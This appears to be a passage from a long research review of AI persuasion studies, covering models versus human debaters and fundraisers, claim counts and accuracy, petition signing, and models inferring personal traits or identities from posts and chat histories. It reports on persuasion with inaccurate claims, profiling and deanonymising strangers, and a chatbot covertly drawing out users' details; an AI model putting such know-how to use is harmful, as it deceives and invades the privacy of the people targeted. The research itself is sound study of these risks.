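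Uneven dropout may also have biased the comparison. Targets generally waited longer for a human partner than for a model, and in the first two experiments more of those assigned to a human dropped out before giving their final ratings. If the people who left were the easiest to persuade, the human persuaders would look less effective than they were. But only about 5% of targets dropped out, and models stayed ahead when Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the results under pessimistic assumptions about the dropouts. The human persuaders also did not seem to tire, even when they held several conversations in a row.

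### Whether any individual beat the models

Because a group average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasive each person was in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the models' result. The estimates cover fewer than 318 people, because 43 of them are for debaters who returned for the coaching experiment.

Estimates for individual debaters are rough because the 56 debaters in the first experiment held only 1,030 conversations, or about 18 each. A debater who happened to get stubborn targets would look less persuasive than they were. The variation between debaters after accounting for chance is more informative. Hackenburg and colleagues put its standard deviation within groups at about 0.7 points, and they detected no differences beyond chance among the uncoached debaters. If 0.7 is right, a debater two standard deviations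 above average would be only 1.4 points more persuasive than a typical one, which is less than a third of the 4.6-point gap.

However, this small spread is hard to reconcile with the tournament results. The winners were 2.6 points more persuasive than random laypeople, far more than selection could produce if ordinary people differed by only 0.7 points. Practice and the prospect of prizes may have improved the winners' performance, or people may differ more than the estimate suggests. A rare person might therefore be able to beat the models at this task, but none of the 56 exceptional debaters, who were obvious candidates, did so.

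### The limits of a chat window

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the ban on pasting may have slowed people down. The debaters took about a minute and a half per message, while a professional who sells or campaigns by text message can keep a file of tested answers and paste in the right one.

The delay could matter a lot, since the coached debaters matched the models once the models had to write at human speed and length. An alternative would be to let people submit their own answers in advance and paste only from those. That would be closer to how a well-organised text campaign works, and it might narrow the gap.

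A bigger objection is that the canvassers had to type instead of speaking in person. In earlier field experiments, canvassers made lasting changes to political attitudes by talking to people at their doors, which is one reason Hackenburg and colleagues wanted them as opponents. In a chat window, the target doesn't see a real person who has made the effort to come to their door.

In reply, the researchers cite two large studies. In one, political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. In the other, adding high-quality, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. The listening study is more relevant, because talking to a canvasser on your doorstep is more like a video conversation than like watching a political video. Neither study compared skilled canvassers with a model, so this evidence doesn't show which would be more persuasive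 in person.

In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, on the target's values, or on open questions and careful listening than on facts. The models were still 6.0 points ahead of people in those conversations (confidence interval 4.4 to 7.6), which were no more persuasive than the ones in which people relied on information. People therefore probably didn't lose just because they tried to compete on facts, where a model has an obvious advantage.

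This is good evidence against the idea that human persuaders simply picked the wrong strategy. It is less conclusive about how well stories and listening work. Persuaders chose their own approach and described it afterwards, so those who told stories may have differed in other ways from those who cited facts, or had different targets. Stories may also lose more of their force than statistics when someone has to type them to a stranger in 90 seconds.

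All the targets were talking to strangers. Most campaign messages and many scams also come from strangers, but much everyday persuasion comes from people the target knows. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that text messages can be unusually effective when they come from a friend. Their experiments can't show whether a model would be more persuasive than a friend or relative.

### Donations to Save the Children

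The fourth experiment gave the canvassers a task much closer to their job. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 of them from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. After a conversation of about ten minutes, targets could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers told the model, Claude Opus 4.6, to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, an approach that had worked well in an earlier study of political action.

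Of the 2,888 targets, 1,528 talked with Claude, 1,019 talked with a canvasser and 341 were in the control group. Targets who talked with Claude gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. Claude persuaded more people to give something, by 6.0 percentage points, and those who gave donated an average of 12.9 pence more.

The headline claim that AI was more than three times as effective as the professionals comes from dividing 21.3 by 6.6. In the June version the figure was "nearly" three times. This ratio is much less certain than the result behind it, because the divisor, the canvassers' effect, has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the true ratio could be much higher or lower.

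The uncertainty comes largely from the small control group. Both effects are measured against it, so if its members happened to be unusually generous or stingy, both effects would be wrong in the same direction. The difference between Claude and the canvassers doesn't depend on the control group in this way and is quite well established at 14.7 pence, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1.

If we hold that difference fixed, the ratio depends heavily on how much the canvassers raised. If they raised 11.6 pence, Claude raised 26.3, or about 2.3 times as much. If they raised only 1.5 pence, Claude raised 16.2, or nearly 11 times as much. The experiment leaves little doubt that Claude raised more than the canvassers, but this rough calculation shows why "about 15 pence more" is a better summary than "three times as effective".

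Targets also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to. That counts against the idea that the canvassers, though weaker on facts, came across as warmer, at least in text. These ratings need some caution, because Claude scored higher on everything the researchers asked about, including all 14 questions about methods of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who have just been convinced may rate their partner highly on everything.

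Linch's doubts about what such small sums mean for real fundraising are harder to answer. AppcoUK raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, which is more than 36 times the most anyone could give in the experiment. The targets were also giving away part of a bonus the researchers had just provided, which is easier than giving their own money.

Claude and the canvassers faced the same low stakes, but these may still have favoured Claude. Much of a fundraiser's skill could lie in persuading people who are reluctant to part with real money, and someone deciding what to do with a spare 20 pence doesn't put up much resistance. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that models may perform differently when the stakes are higher, such as for large or recurring donations. A charity could test this by randomly assigning potential donors to a model or to its usual fundraisers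 and counting how many set up a monthly payment.

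## Why models persuade

The leading explanation for the models' advantage is that they deliver more information and deliver it faster. A debater has to recall a statistic and type it out, while a model can produce 300 words of figures, examples and expert opinion almost instantly. In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues tested this idea by coaching the debaters and slowing the models down.

### Coached debaters and slower models

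Of the 56 debaters who had lost to the models, 43 came back for a second experiment. The researchers gave them a practice tool built around the AI that had beaten them. Debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions, and review their own earlier conversations, each marked with how much the target's view had changed. At any point in a transcript, they could also see what the model would have written in their place. They spent two four-hour sessions with the tool and then argued the same issues again.

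The coaching made their messages 19% longer and added about 1.6 fact-checkable claims per conversation, a 54% increase. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be due to chance.

The researchers also ran a restricted version of the models, which had to write about as much as a debater and take about as long over it. The delay was easy to impose, because software could hold each reply back for around 92 seconds. Length was harder. Models that were supposed to write about 51 words often wrote more or fewer, so the researchers changed the requested length every day to pull the overall average back towards the debaters':

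requested length = (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already finished. If the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, the next request would be for (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Claims per conversation | Points behind the unrestricted models |
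|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted models | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |
| Restricted models | 55 | 92 | about 12 | 4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4 to 5 | 4.1 |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | about 3 | 6.0 |

The restrictions eliminated the models' lead over the coached debaters, leaving an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Targets stayed for an average of 6.4 turns with the slower models and 6.5 with the unrestricted ones, so lost patience alone does not explain the result.

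When the models were restricted, targets' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on 100-point scales. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by six or seven points, and targets found the slower models more human-like. These results suggest that warmth was not the models' main strength.

### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues also used software to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across 13 groups of persuaders, some human and some AI, the groups that made more claims persuaded more. A straight line through the 13 group averages, with claims on a logarithmic scale, accounts for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The fit was just as close among the human groups alone, so the pattern doesn't come only from the gap between people and machines. The number of claims also predicted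 persuasion better than the number of words did. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect any advantage for the models.

None of this proves that the number of claims is the cause. The restrictions changed length and speed together, and either could matter for other reasons. A wait of a minute and a half gives the target time to think of objections. A 55-word message has less room for claims, but also less room to explain them or answer what the target just said. Separating these effects would require testing other versions, such as a model that writes long messages slowly or one that writes long messages with few facts.

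A different weakness of the correlation is that nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make more or fewer claims. World-class debaters differ from survey-site users in much more than the number of facts they cite, and the better models may choose better arguments as well as make more of them. With only 13 averages, almost any trait that separates strong persuaders from weak ones would produce a similar correlation.

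Claim counts don't explain all the differences in the table. A drop from 37 claims to 12, about two-thirds, went with a loss of 4.2 points, yet the coached debaters made roughly 60% fewer claims than the restricted models and were just as persuasive. Either the debaters got more out of each claim, or the restrictions hurt the models in some way besides reducing the number of claims. When the adjusted comparison includes the restricted models, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than models for the same number of claims, although the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero.

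Even if the number of claims does matter, Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why. Each claim might persuade a little. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument that works on a particular person. Or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing them, in which case adding weak arguments would work too.

### Taking the facts away

A more direct test is to remove the facts and measure how much persuasion remains. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) did this with conversations in which an AI argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. In the first experiment, with 1,290 Americans, the ordinary conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. It instead used stories, analogies and appeals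 to emotion, such as asking believers in a 9/11 conspiracy to think about the victims and rescue workers.

Other changes made no detectable difference. Targets changed their beliefs about as much when they knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, or when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate. A model instructed to inform rather than persuade did much less to build rapport, but still reduced belief by 11.6 points. Costello and colleagues also cite experiments by Lin and colleagues on the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, in which AI canvassers were much less persuasive without factual claims.

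This is good evidence that models need facts and reasoning to be very persuasive, at least about conspiracy theories, but much weaker evidence that they need a lot of them. When Costello and colleagues asked the model to be brief, it wrote half as many words and made about 18 claims instead of 26, yet belief still fell by 13.8 points. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. At that rate, making eight or nine fewer claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.5 points. The estimate for the brief version ranged from 1.5 points less persuasive than the ordinary one to 6.9 points more. However, Costello and colleagues' experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, and a rate that comes from arguments about policy may not apply to conspiracy theories.

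Costello and colleagues suggest that persuasion may depend on having the right counterevidence rather than a lot of it. Someone who thinks the moon landings were fake because the flag seemed to wave needs to hear that it had a rod along the top edge, and twenty other facts about the Apollo programme don't address that reason. In their second experiment, a single message that addressed the target's own belief had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Policy arguments may be different, because a target often has no single reason that the persuader can refute, so making more points could help.

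### Size, training and instructions

If models persuade by supplying information, their persuasiveness should depend largely on how much they supply. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults across 707 political issues to find out what makes one model more persuasive than another.

Larger models were slightly more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. This relationship was clear among models the researchers had given the same conversational training. It was too weak to detect among commercial models, because their makers train them differently and those differences can outweigh size. For example, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were thought to be the same size. That is more than the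 3.2 points the researchers' trend line predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that a model's later training matters more than its scale.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways of training models to persuade. Having a model imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.3 points. The other method used a second model, trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the target's view. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for freely downloadable models and brought a small one up to GPT-4o's level. It added only 0.6 points for commercial models, possibly because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to help much.

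The models' instructions mattered about as much. Telling them to argue with facts and evidence worked best, adding a little over two points, while the next best strategy added 1.4. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible worked better than two techniques with good reputations among campaigners: moral reframing, which connects a policy to the target's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the target's views at length.

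Instructions that led models to make more claims also tended to make them more persuasive. This is better evidence for the information account than the comparison of 13 groups, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random. But an instruction to use facts also changes a message's tone and structure, and the correlation of 0.76 is very uncertain (0.05 to 0.99) because it rests on only eight sets of instructions. Across all the conditions in the project, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasiveness, compared with 75% among commercial models.

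Newer models seem to supply more claims without any special training. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the 2025 persuasion instructions with a newer model and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the original experiments. The paper did not compare the models side by side, so something else may explain part of the increase. But if the information account is right, models could become more persuasive as a side effect of general progress.

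### Confident wording

Liu and colleagues offer a rival explanation for why Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat paid humans in their quiz experiment. They suspected that Claude persuaded people partly by sounding certain, so they counted maximizers, which are words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "definitely". Claude used them more often than the human persuaders did, and persuaders who used them more often persuaded quiz takers more often. Combining these two relationships, the researchers attributed about 1.5 points of Claude's nearly eight-point lead to maximizers.

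That is about a fifth of the lead, and under the same analysis the information account could still explain much of the rest. The estimated contribution of Claude's longer chats was much larger, at 6.5 points, but it was imprecise, and its interval just included zero (−0.02 to 12.2). The result for maximizers is therefore more reliable, but maximizers may explain less of the lead.

Liu and colleagues caution that their software counted words without accounting for how the persuader used them, and that maximizers may only accompany some other feature of Claude's writing that makes it persuasive. In their follow-up, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall, which is another reason for doubt.

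The 2026 experiments are stronger evidence against the idea. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their models used fewer maximizers and fewer milder intensifiers, such as "deeply", than the human persuaders did. The models also hedged less, but adjusting for all three kinds of word did not reduce their advantage, so confident vocabulary can't explain why these newer models were more persuasive.

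Sounding confident could still have helped Claude in the quiz. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a trivia question has little to go on except how sure the other person sounds, whereas someone discussing government policy can consider the reasons. A message can also convey confidence without using any of the words on these lists, for instance by giving an exact figure, and that kind of confidence is hard to separate from the information itself.

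### The cost in accuracy

A model that makes 37 claims in a quarter of an hour will get some of them wrong. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the most persuasive conditions tended to be the least accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when its instructions emphasised facts and evidence, and 78% of the time otherwise. It was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version.

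The researchers then picked the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, its training and its instructions. These moved targets by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They contained 22 claims each, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the usual share.

The evidence suggests this happens because a model asked for more and more facts runs out of accurate ones, not because falsehoods persuade better than facts. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, inaccurate claims were not associated with extra persuasion in any of the 2025 experiments. They also told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

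False claims don't seem any less persuasive than true ones, either. Across the 13 groups in the 2026 experiments, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² of 0.75) than the total number of claims (0.89). If only true claims persuaded people, leaving out the false ones should have improved the prediction. The gap is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from the same 13 averages and errors by the fact-checking software would lower the figure for accurate claims.

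Targets hardly noticed the falsehoods. After each conversation, they rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between these ratings and the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers became warier of Claude after it argued for answers they were sure were wrong, but few people know enough about British policy to catch a false statistic.

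If audiences can't filter out false claims, accuracy depends on whoever builds and instructs the model. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Vargiu and Nai (2025) warn in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that chatbots' facts are less reliable when they argue for right-wing positions. In comments quoted by Nature Asia (2025), they add that this kind of persuasion can exploit gaps in models' knowledge and spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when models are explicitly told to stay truthful.

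### Changing minds and prompting action

All of this evidence concerns what people believe, and getting them to act appears to work differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments in which models tried to get nearly 15,000 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and tree protection. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Conversations with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

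Facts about the issue gave the models no special advantage in getting people to sign petitions. In the first experiment, instructions to use such facts raised support for the petition nearly three times as much as other instructions did, but had almost the same effect on signing (12 points against 13). The second experiment compared eight strategies. Using facts about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. A model that could combine all the strategies freely did best, with a gain of 23.7 points.

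Attitudes and signing may still be somewhat related, however. One experiment had 15 conditions and the other had eight, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Information also still produced 16 extra signatures per hundred people, a gain most campaigns would be very happy with.

Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Someone who already wants to end child poverty gains little from another statistic, but may need prompting to sign. That would explain why facts that change attitudes do less to produce signatures.

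Signing a petition a few minutes after a friendly chat is easy, and the strategies might rank differently for a more demanding request. The results also don't fully explain the models' lead over people. Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their models down only in arguments about policy. Claude was writing at full speed and length when it raised more money than the professional canvassers, and nobody has tested whether it would still have raised more at the canvassers' speed and length.

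## What a model can learn about a person from public traces

A persuader needs a description of a person before fitting a message to them. If the person is a stranger, the description might be based on a few hundred forum comments, a profile picture, a page on an employer's website and a finishing time from a charity run. A language model can write one from these sources within minutes.

### Stated, found and guessed

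The description will mix facts the person stated, facts that turned up in a search, and guesses based on their wording and interests. Take this invented post:

> Off nights at last. Missed the 6.40 ferry by a minute, so sunrise at the terminal with a cold sausage roll. Little one's sports day at 10, no chance I'm sleeping before that.

| Conclusion | Basis | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Works nights | Stated | The post may be years old |
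| Lives near a particular harbour | A search for 6.40 ferries | Several routes may match, or the timetable may have changed |
| Has a child at a particular school | A search for local sports days | The "little one" may be a grandchild or a nephew |
| Is British | "Sausage roll", "sports day" | Australians and New Zealanders use both phrases |
| Is a nurse, female, about 35 | Assumptions about who works nights and posts about children | Fathers and security guards also fit |

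Mistakes also carry over. If the model picks the wrong ferry, it will look for the school in the wrong town.

*Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) tested a system on volunteers' public social media data and measured stated and inferred facts separately. The system scored 97.3% at extracting stated facts on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong and missed answers. Its inferences scored an average of 4.73 out of 5. The two scales are not directly comparable, so we can't conclude from these scores that the inferences were nearly as reliable as the extracted facts.

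A long profile is likely to contain errors. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), a system built on GPT-4 produced an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user. If 90% were correct, eight or nine per user would still be wrong, and a persuader wouldn't know which ones.

Searching can also put a name to an anonymous account. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a test on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the answers. According to The Straits Times, the AI identified about two-thirds of them. The researchers caution that these people are much easier to identify than most users who post under a pseudonym.

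### Reading between the lines on Reddit

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2023) ran the first comprehensive test of whether models can infer personal traits from ordinary text. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and asked nine models to guess each writer's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. In one example, a commuter complains about getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer is from Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

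GPT-4's first guess about a personal attribute was right 85.5% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and birthplace (93%), and worst on education (68%) and income (63%). The researchers estimate that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and were 240 times as fast.

The 85.5% is the share of GPT-4's answers that matched the researchers' own reading of the comments. Staab and colleagues didn't ask the Reddit users about themselves, and they counted only the attributes they felt quite certain about, which left 1,066 answers, or about two per profile, out of more than 4,000 possible. GPT-4 could therefore find most of what a careful human reader would find, but the test doesn't show how well it guesses when the comments give a human reader little evidence.

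Removing obvious details gave only partial protection. When Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to blank out places, names, ages and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86% to 55%. The tool worked best on facts that people had stated directly, where accuracy fell from 85% to 44%. For the facts that human readers found hardest to infer, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%, but those percentages imply just 13 cases, so the drop amounts to one extra mistake.

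Political views can also show in posts about other subjects. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, asked GPT-4o to infer whether Reddit users were Republicans or Democrats from their comments in non-political forums. From a user's comments in a single forum, it had an F1 score of 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. When the researchers combined its most confident guesses about each user, the score rose to 0.80. On a second site, Debate.org, posts about religion revealed more about users' politics than posts about sport or music did.

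GPT-4o's guesses were also better when its confidence was higher. On single texts, its least confident guesses were about as good as a coin toss, while its most confident ones scored above 0.8. A persuader could therefore tailor messages only to the people the model classifies with high confidence and send everyone else a generic one. But Lee and colleagues chose Reddit users whose comments were popular in r/Conservative or r/democrats. Such committed partisans are probably easier to classify than people with mixed or weak views.

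### Starting from a username

Staab and colleagues gave the models the comments to read, but in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models with web access only a username on X, formerly Twitter. They created 48 fake accounts, each with an assigned age, gender, class and political leaning, and posted 30 AI-written tweets from each. X suspended 21 of the accounts, leaving 27. The team also used the accounts of 1,384 real people who had shared their usernames and answered questions about themselves in a 2018 survey.

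| Attribute | GPT-4o, fake accounts | o3, fake accounts | GPT-4o, real people | o3, real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 45% | 31% | 72% | 90% |
| Gender | 93% | 93% | 78% | 79% |
| Class | 52% | 41% | 88% | 65% |
| Politics | 48% | 52% | 59% | 42% |

The models, both from OpenAI, never refused to answer. Some of the high scores are less impressive because the answer categories were broad. One of the four age brackets ran from 25 to 64, so always guessing that bracket would probably have scored well. For class, the researchers merged three of the survey's five answers into "middle class", which made that a safe guess too. The gender result is more informative, because women made up 55% of the original survey sample and always guessing "female" would have scored far below 78%.

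Politics was the hardest attribute to infer for real people. This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' results, because the survey included moderates while the Reddit sample was limited to partisans. Moderates, whom a campaign would most want to find, may be the hardest to recognise.

Accuracy also depended heavily on how the researchers asked. They tried six combinations of wording and account identifier, and o3's accuracy on class ranged from 18% to 65% for the same people. The table shows a combination that did fairly well overall, so a persuader who used a different one might get much worse results.

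Alizadeh and colleagues had planned to leave out parts of some profiles to find out which parts the models relied on. The suspensions ruined much of this experiment because they removed all 16 accounts without a written bio. Among the remaining accounts, all three models guessed gender better when the account had a profile picture. Neither OpenAI model correctly guessed the class of any account that had no picture or followed nobody. With so few accounts, none of these differences was statistically significant.

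The suspended accounts accidentally showed that a persuader who asks a model for a profile will get one even when there is almost nothing to base it on. Only a name and picture remained visible, yet the models still described the owners, and were about as accurate on gender and politics as they were for working accounts. This suggests that they relied heavily on first names to guess gender. The politics result means little, because the OpenAI models' guesses about the working accounts were no better than a coin toss.

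### Showing people their own profiles

In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson (2026) recruited 262 participants to try what seemed to be a new social network, where all the other users were bots. Participants created a profile and spent at least five minutes posting, commenting, liking and following. The researchers revealed only afterwards that a model could infer personal traits from this activity, and 218 participants received a report about them written by GPT-4o.

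GPT-4o's guesses matched the participants' records on the recruitment site 78% of the time for gender and 43% of the time for age bracket. It tended to guess too young, which pleased several participants. Others said they were surprised or "freaked out", and 57% said they expected to think more carefully about what they did online. The study didn't check whether they did.

GPT-4o had only five minutes of activity to work from, but some participants had typed their region into their profile, which helps explain why participants rated its guesses about region as more accurate than those about age. A few said they had entered false details on purpose. More active participants rated their reports only slightly better (a correlation of 0.09), and this trend did not hold for those who had liked posts in bulk.

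Gender accuracy was about 78% both here and among Alizadeh and colleagues' survey participants, compared with 98% in the Reddit study. The studies used different models and material, and they also checked the guesses against different evidence. The two lower figures are probably a better guide to accuracy on a random stranger, because they come from checking guesses against people's own records, including those of people who gave few clues.

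### Public posts and private chats

People write public posts for others to read, but they also ask chatbots about private matters such as a rash, a debt or a row with their sister. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information, most often about work or education.

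The researchers then removed messages in which users directly stated personal details such as their age, gender or religion, and asked Meta's Llama 3.3 to profile 1,057 of the users from the remaining messages. It scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket (again F1, where 1 is perfect). Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23, respectively.

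The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man and fluent English as a sign that they were American. It identified only half of the women as women, placed about half of the Pakistanis in other countries, often the United States or Britain, and didn't get the age right for any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. A persuader relying on such a profile could address a Pakistani woman as an American man.

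Personality is harder to infer than demographics. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users in the United States and Britain. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort users into three groups on each of five standard personality traits. The best result they highlight was for extraversion, where accuracy was 44% above the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection. That is a relative gain, so if the baseline were one in three, accuracy would be 48%.

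Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that RoBERTa classifiers reached at most 61% accuracy. They did well on agreeableness and emotional stability but worse on conscientiousness, and longer chat histories improved their accuracy. A much larger model might do better, but size alone doesn't solve the problem. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested three newer models on 555 interviews about people's recent emotional and social experiences and concluded that the models' ability to infer personality was still limited. These limits matter because messages matched to a reader's psychology need a correct personality profile.

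It isn't clear how much more chats reveal than public posts, because these studies didn't compare the two for the same people. Zaman and Garimella came closest by comparing the ChatGPT histories of 212 Indian users with their Google and YouTube histories, which are also private. The chats were better for inferring age, education and voting preference, while searches were better for gender, religion and income.

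Public posts and chat histories differ more clearly in who can see them. Anyone can collect public posts, but a chat history is normally available only to the user and the company that runs the chatbot, unless it is leaked, shared or sold. A chatbot can also draw out personal details by asking questions. Staab and colleagues simulated one that posed as a friendly companion while trying to learn the user's age, sex and location. It guessed correctly 59% of the time, although the "users" were copies of GPT-4 instructed not to reveal these facts.

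Newer models still have gaps. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) examines what GPT-5.2 Thinking, a more recent OpenAI model, infers from conversations. The model's inferences about users' interests scored high 80% of the time, compared with 67% for where they live and 45% for who is in their family. Most of the other figures come from models that are now several generations old, and today's models may well notice more clues. But o3 did worse than the older GPT-4o on class and politics, and no model can reliably infer a fact that left no trace in the text.

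### From a profile to a persuasive message

All these studies test whether a description is correct, not whether it helps to persuade anyone. Casoria and Romano went further and had their system predict how each participant would rank several personalised approaches of the kind a fraudster might use. The predictions matched people's actual choices better than chance. But someone who picks the most appealing of several messages in a study might still delete all of them if they arrived by email.

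A persuader also has to know how to use the facts. It isn't obvious which argument about housing policy would work best on a tired parent who commutes by ferry. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that even facts supplied by the targets themselves made models very little more persuasive.

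## Whether personal information makes a model more persuasive

In the experiments described here, participants filled in a questionnaire or took a personality test, and the researchers used the answers to personalise what a model told them. Bad guesses about the participants therefore can't explain a weak result. The results still seem to conflict, and much of the conflict comes from the teams comparing the personalised messages with different things.

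### The GPT-4 debates

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran an experiment that later papers often cite as proof that personal data makes AI more persuasive. They recruited 900 Americans for short typed debates on 30 propositions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants first reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Software then paired each participant with GPT-4 or another participant and randomly assigned them a side to argue, regardless of their own views. Some opponents, both human and AI, could see the participant's answers, and the researchers instructed GPT-4 to use them to choose more convincing arguments.

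Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, with three or four minutes for each. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers then compared the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent's side, using human opponents without personal data as the baseline.

| Opponent | Odds compared with baseline | 95% confidence interval |
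|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | 81.2% higher | 26.0% to 160.7% higher |
| GPT-4 without personal data | 21.9% higher | 16.2% lower to 77.3% higher |
| Human with personal data | 15.7% lower | 42.2% lower to 23.0% higher |

Only GPT-4 with personal data clearly beat the baseline. Salvi and colleagues report this result both as 81% higher odds and as GPT-4 being more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. The two figures are equivalent, because if the human comes out ahead the other 35.6% of the time, GPT-4's odds are 64.4 / 35.6 = 1.81, which is 81% higher than even odds.

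The 64% figure leaves out ties, which are likely to be common on a five-point scale. Each participant also debated only once, so the comparison is between different people who faced different opponents. For these reasons, neither figure means that GPT-4 changed 64% of people's minds. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4's advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or about 9 points on a 0–100 scale.

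Isolating the effect of the personal data requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. The results above don't do this, because GPT-4 with the data was a different persuader from the baseline and also knew more about its target. The original article reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the data (P = 0.04), but this was a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the odds were 48.7% higher with the data, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (P = 0.07). This estimate matches the figures in the table (1.812 / 1.219 = 1.49).

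The corrected result leaves open whether personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. The estimate is fairly large, and the test compared only 150 people with another 150, so it could easily have missed a real effect. But the data may also have done nothing, and Salvi and colleagues now write that this comparison alone can't establish an advantage for personalisation. Nor does it show that the data helped if GPT-4 clearly beat people only when it had the data, because chance alone can make one result significant and the other not.

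*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared the month after the correction, still repeats the mistake. It cites the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data and doesn't mention that this persuader was a human. Its own experiment personalises every persuasive text, so it can't test whether personalising helps.

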